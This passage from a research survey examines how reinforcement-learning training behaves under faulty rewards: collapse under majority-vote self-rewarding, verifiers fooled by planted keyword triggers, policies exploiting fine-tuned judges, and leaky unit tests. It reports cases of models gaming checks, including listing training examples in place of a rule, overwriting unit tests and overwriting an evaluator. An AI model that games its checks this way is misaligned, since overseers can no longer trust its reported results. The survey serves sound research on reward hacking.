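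With half the labels wrong, AIME accuracy showed signs of collapse after about 400 steps, compared with a decline after about 200 when all the labels were wrong. Five modified versions of GRPO, including DAPO and a method that corrects for the known error rate, didn't change this. None of them improved on plain GRPO by more than 2 points on all the benchmarks, and all stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below training on clean labels. Two of the five change the clipping rule, which could hardly help with only one update per batch. The failure of the error-rate correction is easier to interpret, because the method assumes that errors are random and here they depended entirely on the problem.

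Human annotators make different mistakes from a model, so Zhu and Kang also tested BIRD, a dataset with natural errors. It pairs each question about a database with a reference query written in SQL. The model earns a reward when its query returns the same result as the reference. Two annotators checked 600 training examples and corrected 372 (62%). Zhu and Kang then trained five models, with 32 billion to 685 billion parameters, for ten epochs on either the original or the corrected version. Accuracy was 5.7 to 12.1 points lower with the original version.

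The result shows that natural errors hurt performance in models much larger than those in most of these experiments, but not that the errors taught the models anything false. Some faulty reference queries return a result that no sensible query would reproduce, so they act as inactive labels and only waste the example. The models with corrected data had 600 useful examples and the others had as few as 228, so part of the performance gap may come from having less to learn from. Training on the 228 sound examples alone would separate this effect from any harm done by learning from wrong labels.

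### Rewarding agreement with the majority

Some methods train without an answer key. A majority-vote reward uses the most common final answer among several responses to a problem as the label, and gives a reward of 1 to every response that matches it. In *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025) sampled 32 responses per problem and recomputed the majority at every step, so the label can change as the policy changes. The method works at first because a model's most common answer is correct more often than a single response is.

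He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, analyze what repeated voting does to a single problem. Let p be the share of responses that give the majority answer. With a KL penalty of strength β, the best policy for the current label has a new share

p′ = p·e^(1/β) / (p·e^(1/β) + 1 − p)

Each such update multiplies the odds of the majority answer by e^(1/β) and lowers the probabilities of all other answers by the same factor. The next vote is drawn from the updated policy, where the same answer has a larger lead.

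Take a problem on which the model gives one particular wrong answer 30% of the time, the correct answer 20% of the time, and scattered other answers in the remaining half. With β = 1, the updates have this effect:

| Updates | Majority answer (wrong) | Correct answer | Other answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 20.0% | 50.0% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 13.2% | 33.0% |
| 2 | 76.0% | 6.9% | 17.1% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 3.0% | 7.4% |
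| 5 | 98.5% | 0.4% | 1.1% |

He et al. prove that, under two assumptions, the policy ends up giving only its first majority answer, and the share of all other answers is multiplied by e^(−1/β) each iteration. The assumptions are that the majority answer never changes, which holds if each vote includes enough responses, and that its share rises with every update. If the first majority answer is correct, the model becomes reliable on that problem; otherwise it stops giving the correct answer it used to find one time in five.

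The stated rate is a best case because it assumes each update reaches the optimum, while real training takes one gradient step per vote. The share could also rise at every step and still level off below 1, so the direction of change is better supported than the speed. The derivation also measures the KL penalty from the current policy. If the penalty were instead measured from the original model, as in many recipes, the optimum in the example would stay at 53.8% however long training lasted.

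Taking more votes does not correct a majority-vote label when the model's most likely answer is wrong. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) divides the error of a vote into two parts. Chance error occurs when the sampled majority differs from the model's most likely answer, and bias occurs when that most likely answer is wrong. For a problem with two possible answers, where the model gives the correct one with probability ρ, the probability of a chance error with m responses is at most exp(−2m(ρ − ½)²). This bound shrinks quickly as m grows, but the bias remains.

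When the model is biased toward the wrong answer on a problem, a vote produces a correct label only by luck, and larger groups make this less likely. If ρ is 0.4, a vote among 15 responses picks the correct answer 21% of the time, and a vote among 63 does so only about 5% of the time.

He et al. also looked for this entrenchment directly. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 problems from MATH-500, one at a time, for 100 epochs each. The reward was the model's confidence in its own response instead of a vote, but the theory predicts the same concentration. The model's most likely answer changed from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model only became more confident in its initial answer.

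### Early gains and later collapse

With large training sets, runs on majority-vote rewards start well. He et al. trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, and tested it on three sets of competition problems. Early in training, majority-vote rewards produced accuracy equal to or higher than correct labels did on all three. Later, the majority-vote reward kept rising, but accuracy and the share of rewards that agreed with the correct answers both fell.

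Shafayat and colleagues saw the same with Qwen2.5-Math-7B on a version of the same problems. Accuracy rose as fast as it did with correct labels and peaked between steps 400 and 600, at roughly twice the starting score and three quarters of the accuracy eventually reached with correct labels. It then fell sharply, just as the voting reward and the KL divergence from the starting model both jumped. In another run from 2026, accuracy fell from 44.0% to 2.4% while the reward rose.

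Someone watching only the reward would see nothing wrong in any of these runs. Under random errors the reward follows accuracy, but under majority voting it measures agreement, which is highest when the model always gives the same answer, right or wrong.

Better settings delay the collapse. He and colleagues tuned the sampling temperature, the batch size for updates, the KL penalty and the number of rollouts, and training eventually degraded under nearly every setting. When they combined the most helpful choices, the model still collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or about four epochs. They conclude that the reward itself causes the collapse, not poor engineering. The evidence is strong for one 1.7-billion-parameter model, but they tuned only four settings, so some other change might still help.

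Other rewards that a model generates for itself also fail, each in its own way. He and colleagues compared the majority vote with four measures of confidence:

- **Probability of the whole response:** This is a product over tokens, so it favors short responses, and the model's answers became too brief.
- **Low entropy, in two versions:** Both versions average over the response, and the model could satisfy them by repeating predictable text.
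- **Self-certainty:** This compares each prediction with a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. Like the majority vote, it degraded slowly and didn't collapse within one epoch.

Runs that degrade slowly can still become unstable later. In *Don't Peek at the Answer*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained for ten epochs on 7,500 problems from MATH. Their self-certainty run collapsed into confident repetition, and their majority-vote run ended with high agreement and almost no correct answers. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, avoided the early collapse but declined later.

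### How one answer spreads to every problem

The theorem doesn't explain an accuracy near zero. If the model settled on its first majority answer for each problem, its accuracy on the training problems would approach the share of majorities that were correct at the start. That share is usually higher than the starting accuracy. For accuracy to fall almost to zero, the majority answers must have changed, which the theorem's first assumption rules out.

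Shafayat and colleagues found that after collapse, the model wrote an essentially random string of tokens followed by the same final answer, almost regardless of the problem. Ye and colleagues counted the distinct final answers per batch and saw the number shrink until whole batches, and then successive batches, shared one answer. A constant answer gets the maximum reward under a majority vote because all responses to each problem agree.

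To explain how training gets there, Ye and colleagues treat the final answer as one choice among many. Each answer's score has one part that depends on the problem and another that is the same for all problems.

1. On each problem, the responses that give the majority answer have positive advantages, so the update raises that answer's score.
2. Some of the increase goes into the shared part. An answer that wins on many problems therefore becomes more likely on all of them.
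3. It then wins more votes, including on problems where it used to be rare, and its shared score rises again.
4. Once every response agrees, the updates stop. If a different answer appears now and then, it loses the vote and the update pushes it back down.

The KL penalty pushes the change toward the final answer. It adds up over tokens, so altering hundreds of tokens of reasoning incurs a larger penalty than altering the two or three that state the result. In the majority-vote runs, the divergence rose sharply on the answer tokens and much more slowly on the rest. This may be why Ye and colleagues measured a low overall divergence after collapse, while Shafayat and colleagues, with a penalty a fifth as strong, saw it jump.

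The argument shows that a model would get stuck if it reached a constant answer, but not that training must lead there. Ye and colleagues provide better evidence from an experiment in which they still computed rewards from the final answers but excluded the answer tokens from the update, so that only the reasoning was trained. For all ten epochs, accuracy stayed close to that of a run with correct labels. Training also remained stable when the answer tokens received a quarter of the usual update, but it slowly deteriorated at half and quickly collapsed at three quarters.

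Keeping the labels fixed throughout training also prevents the collapse. Shafayat and colleagues took majority votes from the starting model once, stored them, and trained on the stored labels. Performance was comparable to the best achieved with labels that changed during training, and training stayed stable. The stored labels contained the same initial mistakes, but giving every problem the same answer can't match thousands of different labels, so the model still has to respond to the problem to earn a reward. The same reasoning explains why Zhu and Kang's model lost around ten points rather than collapsing when it was trained on labels that were all wrong but fixed and specific to each problem.

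### Small training sets and test-time training

Training sets of a few dozen problems don't lead to collapse, even after hundreds of repetitions. He and colleagues took random subsets of DAPO-17k and trained on each for 600 steps with a majority-vote reward. The model remained stable with 32 or 128 problems, but not with 512 or more. In repeat runs with three random seeds, it never collapsed with 32 problems and always did with 512.

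At 32 problems per step, the model went through the smallest subset 600 times, so repetition does not explain the danger of labels that change during training. If anything, repetition protects the model, because its responses to each problem soon agree and leave nothing to update. Shafayat and colleagues give the same explanation for a run on the 30 questions of AIME 2024. A large set keeps supplying problems on which the responses still disagree, and each of these can strengthen a single answer that earns reward on every problem. In Shafayat and colleagues' DAPO run, accuracy peaked about halfway through the first epoch, before the model had seen any problem twice.

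He and colleagues also built a subset of 32 problems on which the majority answer was wrong. After 100 steps, none of the labels was correct, but accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC 2023 had improved. Short runs with incorrect labels produced similar gains, and elicitation is again the likely explanation. They measured a KL divergence from the starting model of only 0.057 after 600 steps on 32 ordinary problems, and about twice that on 512. They suggest that training on small sets changes the model's behavior on those problems but not in general.

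This makes majority voting better suited to test-time training, in which the model trains on the questions it has to answer, without seeing the answers. Zuo and colleagues introduced this as test-time reinforcement learning in 2025. Ye and colleagues applied it to five mathematics benchmarks for 30 epochs and reported both the accuracy of single responses and pass@k, with k between 4 and 16. The table gives averages over the five benchmarks, calculated from their scores.

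| Model | Single response, before | Single response, after | Pass@k, before | Pass@k, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base | 27.3% | 38.0% | 49.6% | 47.3% |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 27.6% | 33.2% | 46.3% | 37.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.7% | 46.9% | 56.8% | 52.2% |

In all three models, single responses became more accurate, while the models solved fewer problems when given several attempts. Ye and colleagues average all ten scores of the Llama model, which combines these two opposite changes. They read the resulting fall from 36.9 to 35.1 as convergence on wrong answers. The sharpening theorem predicts this trade-off when the first majority is right on some problems and wrong on others. The trade-off benefits a user who wants one answer to each of these questions, but it makes the model a worse starting point for further training, because on some problems it no longer finds the correct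 answers that a better reward could have reinforced.

### Wrong majorities on harder problems

A model's most common answer is wrong more often on harder problems. One estimate is that it is wrong on about 26% of MATH-500 questions and 73% of AIME 2024 questions, though the exact figures depend on the model. At those rates, a policy that learned to always give its initial most common answer would score about 74% on MATH-500 and 27% on AIME 2024. Voting is therefore far less useful on the harder set, even if training doesn't collapse.

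When the majority answer is wrong, most rewards can still be correct if the wrong answers are scattered, because few of them match the label. This was the case at the start of Zuo and colleagues' test-time training run, mentioned earlier, when 37% of the labels but 92% of the rewards were correct. Training on majority votes makes the answers converge, so more of the wrong ones match the label and are rewarded. He and colleagues count a model as collapsed when fewer than 1% of its rewards are correct, which happens when nearly every response gives the same wrong answer and is rewarded for it.

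Three comparisons by Shafayat and colleagues suggest that harder training sets collapse sooner, though none of them isolates difficulty:

- **DAPO and MATH:** On the harder DAPO problems, accuracy began to fall after 400 to 600 steps. On the 12,000 easier problems from MATH, it held for two epochs, or about 1,500 steps. The sets also differ in source and size.
- **The easiest third of DAPO:** Training on these problems for three epochs takes about as many steps as one pass through the full set, and accuracy didn't fall. This was true whether they chose the problems by the model's pass rate or by how strongly its responses agreed. But the voting reward quickly approached its maximum, so the model soon had little left to learn from. Easy problems may have prevented the collapse simply by ending the training early.
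- **Old AIME problems:** On 919 competition problems from 1983 to 2023, voting did as well as correct labels for ten epochs. These problems are hard too, so difficulty alone doesn't determine the outcome. The set was small, however, and ten epochs amount to only about 570 steps.

When training collapses depends as much on the model as on the problems. He and colleagues trained several models with the same training set and reward. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed by step 40 and Qwen2.5-1.5B by step 200, while a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model already trained on DeepSeek-R1's solutions kept more than 80% of its rewards correct throughout. Across seven models, those that took longer to collapse under majority voting also gained more from training on correct labels. Both results probably reflect how often a model's most common answer is right, which depends on how difficult the problems are for that model,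 as measured by its starting pass rate.

### When accuracy turned

The table lists the runs whose length is known or can be calculated from the dataset and batch sizes. Step counts are only roughly comparable across studies, because a step contained 32 to 128 problems in some experiments and 16 in others, and learning rates and models also differed. Comparisons within a single study are more reliable.

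| Study | Source of labels | Training problems | Length of run | When accuracy fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and Kang | Fixed, all wrong | 12,769 from DeepScaleR | 600 steps | From about step 200 |
| Zhu and Kang | Fixed, half wrong | DeepScaleR | 600 steps | From about step 400, on AIME |
| Zhu and Kang | Fixed, random integers | DeepScaleR | 2 epochs | By the end of the second epoch |
| Shafayat and colleagues | Current majority | 17,398 from DAPO | Over 600 steps | From step 400–600 |
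| Shafayat and colleagues | Current majority | Easiest third of DAPO | About 1,090 steps | No fall |
| Shafayat and colleagues | Current majority | 12,000 from MATH | Over 1,500 steps | After about step 1,500 |
| Shafayat and colleagues | Current majority | 919 from AIME | About 570 steps | No fall |
| He and colleagues | Current majority, most stable settings | About 17,000 from DAPO | At least 1,000 steps | Around step 1,000 |
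| He and colleagues | Current majority | 512 or more from DAPO | 600 steps | Before step 600 |
| He and colleagues | Current majority | 32 or 128 from DAPO | 600 steps | No fall |
| Ye and colleagues | Current majority | 7,500 from MATH | About 590 steps | Near zero by the end |

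## Errors in the reward that the model learns to trigger

A verifier that wrongly accepts a particular phrase or style of answer does so on every problem, whereas a wrong label affects only one. The model can therefore earn the reward throughout training by learning a single pattern. In experiments with such errors, the results have ranged from no detectable damage to an accuracy near zero, and the error rate before training is a poor guide to the outcome.

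### Planted errors in decimal sums

Egashira and colleagues planted one error at a time in an otherwise perfect verifier. They trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B on their decimal sums for 500 steps with DAPO, then tested them on 500 new sums. The table gives the percentage of single responses that were correct.

| Verifier's error | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| (Before training) | 20.6 | 16.2 |
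| None | 85.6 | 93.5 |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2 | 87.4 |
| Rejects half of correct answers at random | 84.1 | 80.0 |
| Rejects solutions with displayed formulas | 85.2 | 93.0 |
| Rejects solutions without displayed formulas | 85.1 | 84.6 |
| Accepts answers within 10% | 69.2 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "Certainly" | 64.3 | 54.3 |
| Accepts any response containing "python" | 0.6 | 2.0 |

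Systematic false negatives mostly delayed training, because the models learned to avoid them. In the most extreme case, the verifier rejected every answer in English, so at first almost no correct answer earned a reward. Qwen switched to Chinese, OLMo found a way past the language detector, and both then improved. But a model can't avoid every false negative, and if a verifier rejects all answers in some subject, the model learns nothing from training on that subject.

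With the 10% tolerance, nearly all the wrong answers fell within the margin by about step 50, so almost every response earned the reward and the models had little left to learn from. Their accuracy levelled off well below that of the clean runs, but it didn't collapse, because getting close to the right answer doesn't interfere with getting it exactly right.

The two keywords led to different results because the models learned a different way of answering with each one. When trained with "Certainly", they opened with the word and then mostly worked through the sum correctly, whereas with "python" they wrote code that they couldn't run and made up its output. After training with "python", Qwen failed on most sums even when given several attempts. It solved only 4.0% of them at least once in 16 attempts, compared with 90.0% after training with "Certainly" and 91.0% after clean training.

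The same pattern of delay, plateau and collapse appeared in repeat runs with three random seeds, with two other training algorithms and with a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model.

### Conditional advantage

To explain why one keyword caused a plateau and another a collapse, Egashira and colleagues define the conditional advantage of a trigger t:

C(t) = (1/|S_t|) · Σ A*(y_i), summed over the responses y_i in S_t

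S_t is the set of responses that contain the trigger, and A* is the advantage each response would get from a perfect verifier. A positive conditional advantage means that responses with the trigger tend to be better than average. For example, a group of four might have one correct response, with an advantage of +1.73, and three wrong ones, with −0.58 each. If the trigger appears in the correct response and one wrong one, its conditional advantage is +0.58. If it appears only in wrong responses, the conditional advantage is −0.58.

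They tested this measure on three-word phrases that appeared in 5% to 15% of the untrained OLMo model's responses. For each phrase, they trained a separate model with a verifier that accepted any response containing it. They used all 30 suitable phrases with a positive conditional advantage and a random quarter of the 119 with a negative one. The runs lasted up to 300 steps. Four examples show the main outcomes:

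| Phrase | Starting frequency | Conditional advantage | Final oracle reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | +0.27 | 0.68 |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | +0.21 | 0.72 |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 0.89 |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 0.02 |

The two phrases with a positive conditional advantage are part of sound reasoning. They became more common as the model improved, until most responses contained them and earned the reward whether or not the answer was right. "Reason step by" comes from the prompt, and the model ended up repeating the prompt instead of solving the sum. "Let me verify" was also associated with worse answers, but it was less common at the start, and the model learned to solve the sums without it.

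The starting error rate would not have predicted these results. "To the result" and "reason step by" were about equally common at the start, but their final rewards differ by 0.66. The four examples also don't fit Gupta and Joshi's summary that damage follows conditional advantage times starting frequency, because that product is largest for "to the result", which did far less harm than "reason step by". The sign of the conditional advantage seems to determine what kind of damage a trigger can do, and the starting frequency helps determine whether it does any.

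Changing the tolerance rule gave further evidence against relying on the error rate. Egashira and colleagues halved the range of accepted answers by allowing errors only above the correct value, or only below it. This verifier makes strictly fewer mistakes at the start, but it led to worse final accuracy, especially for OLMo. This is probably because a model with imprecise answers is rewarded most often when they center on the middle of the accepted range. With a 10% margin on both sides, the middle is the correct answer, but with a margin on only one side, it is 5% away.

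Conditional advantage is hard to use as a warning before training. To calculate it, researchers must already know the trigger and have a perfect verifier, in which case they could correct the error instead. The experiment also provides little evidence about very rare triggers, because even the least common phrases appeared in one response in twenty.

### Why some errors surface late

A simplified calculation helps explain why it matters how often the model uses a trigger at the start of training. Suppose the model either tries to solve a problem, with a success rate of p, or uses a trigger that always earns the reward but never gives a correct answer. On average, the trigger earns 1 − p more than trying does. At the start of training on the sums, p is about 0.2, so the difference is about 0.8, but it falls to 0.1 once p reaches 0.9. A trigger that is common at the start can therefore take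 over before the model has learned the task. A rare one may still be rare when the model already solves most problems and the trigger adds little reward.

The same reasoning fits an experiment with less reliable triggers. When the verifier accepted wrong answers containing "python" only half the time, the models didn't exploit the error, and training was almost as fast as with a clean verifier. Solving the sums earns more reward on average than using such a trigger once p exceeds 0.5. When the verifier accepted these answers 80% of the time, training was much slower but didn't fully collapse. Qwen's accuracy first fell, began to recover after about step 100, and ended lower than in the clean run.

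This suggests that exploitable errors are more dangerous on hard tasks. If a model can never solve more than 30% of the problems, a trigger that works half the time will earn more reward than trying to solve them, however long training lasts. Egashira and colleagues didn't test this, because both of their models could learn to solve nearly all the sums.

The calculation also shows why short tests can miss an error. While p stays the same, the odds of a response using the trigger grow by a constant factor per step. Suppose they start at 1 in 10,000 and grow tenfold every 100 steps:

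| Step | Responses that use the trigger |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% |
| 100 | 0.1% |
| 200 | 1% |
| 300 | 9% |
| 400 | 50% |
| 500 | 91% |

The numbers are invented, but any trigger that grows in this way is too rare to affect the average reward for most of early training. In this example, a 200-step test would look almost the same as a run with a clean verifier, but the model would be close to collapse 300 steps later. A short run can therefore be enough to find an exploit, but finding none doesn't show that the verifier is safe.

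Plateaus can also be temporary. In one of Egashira and colleagues' runs with the tolerance rule, this time with Dr. GRPO, accuracy stayed level until about step 200 and then began to fall slightly as the model wrote more near misses.

### Judges and checkers exploited during training

Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *From Accuracy to Robustness*, observed a model exploiting a judge that nobody had deliberately weakened. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics problems with a rule-based checker, and in some runs a language-model judge regraded the answers that the checker rejected. To estimate the oracle reward, they had GPT-4o grade responses to 1,000 training problems at each checkpoint.

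One of the judges was a 1.5-billion-parameter model fine-tuned for the task. Fine-tuning made it more accurate on a fixed set of answers that the rules had rejected. It recognized 62% of the correct answers instead of 49%, and the share of its acceptances that were right rose from 68% to 73%. In training on DeepScaleR, its rewards matched GPT-4o's for about 450 steps. The training reward then surged, and GPT-4o's reward later fell steeply, because the policy had learned to submit answers with no mathematical content, which the judge accepted. When training used the rules alone or the same judge without fine-tuning, the rewards stayed in line with GPT-4o's.

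The fine-tuned judge also failed on two other training sets. On the mathematics set Skywork-OR1, its rewards diverged from GPT-4o's at about step 400, and the policy's best average score was 55.5%, compared with 58.7% when training used the rules alone. On science questions, the rewards diverged at about step 200. The best checkpoint scored 35.9% on a graduate-level science test, slightly below the model's 36.4% before training, while training with the rules alone led to 41.4%.

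A checker with fixed rules can fail in the same way if it tests too little. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) gave models descriptions of trains labelled eastbound or westbound and asked for a rule that explained the labels, such as "trains with a red car go east". The checker tested only whether the rule produced the right labels for those trains, so a list of the eastbound trains also passed. A stricter checker first changed the names of the trains and cars, which makes a list fail but still lets a real rule pass.

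Two copies of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo-3 model were trained for about 500 steps each, one with a weaker checker and one with a stricter checker. In the run with the weaker checker, both checkers' rewards rose together until about step 250. The weaker checker's reward then kept rising while the stricter checker's levelled off, and by the end they were about 3.5 points apart on a 10-point scale. In the run with the stricter checker, the gap stayed near zero. Because the runs differed only in the checker, the weaker checker's incomplete check must have caused the shortcut.

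Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted biases in a judge to measure when a model starts exploiting them. They trained Qwen3-4B on an instruction-following set (VerInstruct) and a set of medical conversations (HealthBench). One judge scored each response against a rubric, and a second judge added a bonus for one irrelevant feature. They considered exploitation to have started once the bonus had clearly raised the average reward and the feature had become common in high-scoring responses.

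The odds ratio in the table compares how often the feature appeared in successful and unsuccessful responses during the first 60 steps. A value above 1 means the feature was more common in successful ones. The last column gives the score on a related benchmark. Without a bias, training led to scores of 33.3 for VerInstruct and 47.4 for HealthBench.

| Training set | Rewarded feature | Odds ratio | Exploited from step | Benchmark score |
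|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct | Certain words | 1.09 | 116 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Format | 0.86 | 301 | 27.3 |
| VerInstruct | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 | 23.7 |
| VerInstruct | Blessings | – | Never | – |
| HealthBench | Blessings | 1.02 | 68 | 43.2 |
| HealthBench | Certain words | 0.91 | 91 | 44.4 |
| HealthBench | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 | 36.1 |
| HealthBench | Format | – | Never | – |

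On both sets, the model exploited features sooner if they were more closely associated with success. By chance alone, the three exploited features would fall into this order on both sets only one time in 36. The result agrees with Egashira and colleagues' finding that rare triggers spread when they accompany correct answers.

The table also shows that the last feature the model exploited did the most damage. On both sets this was self-praise, which lowered the benchmark score by 9.6 and 11.3 points. If the researchers had stopped at step 400, they would have missed it. Each score comes from a single run, so the exact size of the losses is uncertain.

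Whether a model finds an error can also depend on chance. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment on MATH with a judge in which 5 of 10 random seeds led to collapse, mostly within about 170 steps. In another experiment, the policy could overwrite its evaluator, and its early attempts to do so failed and became less frequent before it succeeded. A single run without collapse, or a drop in attempted exploits, is therefore weak evidence that a verifier is safe.

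These studies could tell when the exploitation began only because they had a second source of rewards. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) recommends comparing the training judge with a stronger judge throughout training. If either judge's scores are off by a constant amount, the gap between the two judges' scores stays the same, so a growing gap indicates exploitation. The method fails if both judges have the same weakness. Gupta and Joshi report that policies trained with reasoning models as judges learned to write responses that also fooled the stronger judge.

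### Leaky unit tests that caused little damage

*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) found no growing exploitation of the tests for MBPP, the set of basic Python problems whose tests accept some wrong programs. The main experiment used Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct and 250 of the problems. The reward came from either the original tests, about three per problem, or an extended set of about 105 per problem. Zhang ran each condition five times for 400 steps, without a KL penalty.

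The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the models trained with them scored only 0.20 points lower on held-out problems (90% confidence interval: 0.42 points higher to 0.74 points lower). False positives made up 14.5% of rewarded programs in the first quarter of training and 15.2% in the last. Their share didn't increase when Zhang doubled the training length to 800 steps, or in 400-step runs with two other small models.

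The loss is small partly because the models learned little. Training with either set of tests raised held-out scores by only 1.6 to 2.9 points, so there was little improvement for the false positives to reduce. Zhang's data rule out a large loss in points, but not a loss of a quarter of the improvement.

The rate of false positives stayed steady for a different reason, which is that the errors were specific to particular problems. On the 77 problems that a check before training had identified as leaky, 45.9% of rewarded programs were false positives, compared with 2.1% on the others. A wrong program that passes the tests for one problem earns nothing on the next, so the model had no general habit to learn. Zhang confirmed 55 wrong programs for the error that produced the most false positives, and all 55 were different.

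The untrained models already wrote programs with the same faults, and the reward did little to favor these programs over correct ones. When a group contained both correct programs and false positives, all of them received the same reward. But in about 12% of the groups with at least one passing program, every passing program was a false positive, so the update favored only false positives. Some of these were acceptable programs that failed the extended tests because the tests were faulty. Others were wrong, and training reinforced them much as a fixed wrong label reinforces a wrong answer.

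The leaky tests differ from "python" or an exploitable judge mainly in that their errors don't share a trigger. That would explain why longer training didn't make the errors more frequent, but the small models (1 to 1.5 billion parameters) and short problems could also explain it. Zhang leaves open whether larger models, or models trained for longer, would find more errors to exploit.

### Whether the model can find the error

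An error with a general trigger does no harm if the policy never produces the trigger. When Egashira and colleagues repeated the "python" experiment with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, the model never wrote the word during training, and its accuracy rose as it did with a clean verifier. The same verifier was disastrous for the base models, which already wrote the word often enough for training to reinforce it.

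Something similar may explain why Huang and colleagues saw no exploitation when they trained a policy with a judge they hadn't yet fine-tuned. The judge accepted many meaningless answers when they tested it directly, but they suggest that the policy wasn't capable enough to find this weakness. A stronger policy might find it, so the result doesn't show that the judge is safe.

The type of judge also made a difference. Huang and colleagues trained with a judge that gives its verdict without writing out any reasoning first. This judge almost never accepted the meaningless answers in the direct tests. During training, its rewards stayed within 0.004 of GPT-4o's on a scale from 0 to 1, and accuracy was still high at step 550. They ran this experiment with only one such judge.

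Some triggers are hard to produce even after the model has found them. When Wang and colleagues explicitly asked Qwen3-4B for the format that their biased judge preferred, the model produced it in only 66% of attempts, compared with at least 95% for the other features. The format also spread more slowly than the other features during training, taking about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30% of high-scoring responses, whatever the size of the bonus. Egashira and colleagues saw a similar difficulty when they rewarded responses of a certain length. In most of those runs, the false-positive rate stayed below 30% and training was only delayed.

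Training can reinforce a behavior only after the policy has produced it, so the number of responses matters more for discovering an error in the reward than the number of steps. Egashira and colleagues' models wrote 128,000 responses in 500 steps. Huang and colleagues' policy wrote 8,192 per step, or about 3.7 million before the rewards diverged at step 450. If a policy triggers a particular error once in a million responses, the chance that this happens at least once is 12% in the smaller experiment and 97% in the larger one. One occurrence may not be enough for the policy to learn the behavior.

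Earlier training can teach a model an exploit that it would rarely find through reinforcement learning alone. Gupta and Joshi describe a study in which six models first learned from example solutions, 1.2% of which contained an exploit. Two of the six began to use the exploit within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their true performance collapsed. Without those examples, two of eight models learned to exploit the verifier, and their performance levelled off instead of collapsing.

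### Reward exploitation in released models

Helff and colleagues also tested released models, without further training, on 250 of their train problems at each of four levels of difficulty. GPT-5 nano never listed trains instead of finding a rule on the easiest tasks, but it did on 184 of the 250 hardest, where it found a valid rule only 3% of the time. The larger GPT-5 listed trains on only 4 of all 1,000 tasks. The models trained without RLVR never did, though the researchers had to presume how OpenAI had trained its models.

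GPT-5 mini took the shortcut 0 times at low reasoning effort, 32 times at medium and 84 times at high. From low to high effort, the share of the hardest tasks that it solved with a valid rule also rose, from 8% to 44%. More reasoning therefore helped the model find both real solutions and ways around the checker.

The most direct evidence on training length comes from two open models. OLMo-3 32B never took the shortcut, while OLMo-3.1 32B, which had the same setup but longer reinforcement learning, took it on 13 of the 1,000 tasks. Longer training would produce this pattern if it gradually uncovers exploits, but 13 cases from one pair of models are limited evidence.

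The behavior also occurs outside logic puzzles. Helff and colleagues cite reports from 2025 of models that overwrote unit tests or altered the programs that scored them. Gupta and Joshi cite a test of 13 frontier models on tasks with software tools, in which exploitation rates ranged from 0% to 22.3%.

Such rates show how often a model exploits a check, but they don't measure how sensitive its training was to reward errors. Measuring that would require comparing the model with the same model trained on correct rewards. The system cards and incident reports that developers publish have the same limitation. They may count exploits after large-scale training, but the count doesn't show how capable the model would have become without the errors.

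A model can trigger many reward errors with little loss in performance. In Zhang's experiment, about 15% of rewarded programs were false positives, yet held-out scores barely changed. A low error count may mean that the verifier was sound, that the model hadn't yet found the verifier's weakness, or that the developer had fixed that weakness during training. Measuring the loss also requires a comparison run without the reward errors, which Helff and colleagues had for their 7-billion-parameter model. For the largest models, a second run would roughly double the cost of reinforcement learning.

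## Optimization pressure: how far the reward is allowed to move the model

Damage that appears late in a run may come from the extra training steps or from optimization pressure, meaning how far the model has moved from its starting point, measured by KL divergence. A calculation using the optimal policy under a KL penalty predicts that strong pressure removes most of the harm from random reward errors, but that on a hard problem it can make a rare exploit the model's usual response.

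### What determines the distance

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) reports experiments that trained GPT-3 models by reinforcement learning without a KL penalty. The KL divergence from the initial model grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so doubling the length of a run would quadruple it. But runs of equal length can move the model different distances. In He and colleagues' majority-vote experiments, 600 steps on 512 problems moved the model about twice as far as 600 steps on 32 problems.

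The learning rate has much the same effect as the number of steps. Rad and colleagues derived a law of motion in which the two appear only as a product, so halving the learning rate and doubling the number of steps leads to the same policy if there is no penalty and the steps are small. A low learning rate therefore delays the effects of reward errors but does not prevent them.

Rad and colleagues show that for a small learning rate η, clipping changes the average update only by terms of order η², while the reward's main effect is of order η. With purely random rewards, J is 0 and the main effect vanishes, so a small effect of clipping could be all that remains. Their result would then be compatible with clipping as the explanation for Qwen2.5-Math's gains.

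A KL penalty slows the model's drift from the starting model and also gives training an equilibrium, where the push from the reward balances the pull back toward the starting model.

Developers can also apply optimization pressure without training the model. Best-of-n sampling generates n responses and keeps the one with the highest score. This moves the distribution of answers by a KL divergence of log n − (n − 1)/n nats, using natural logarithms, which is 5.9 nats for 1,000 responses and 10.0 for 60,000. However, these distances are hard to compare across methods. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning used far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, and a model can change in many ways unrelated to the reward.

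### Random errors under strong and weak penalties

Suppose a model solves a problem 20% of the time and the verifier makes only random errors. Under a penalty of strength β, the best policy multiplies the odds of a correct response by exp(J/β). The table compares a perfect verifier with one whose J is 0.3.

| β | Accuracy, J = 1 | Accuracy, J = 0.3 | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 25% | 15 |
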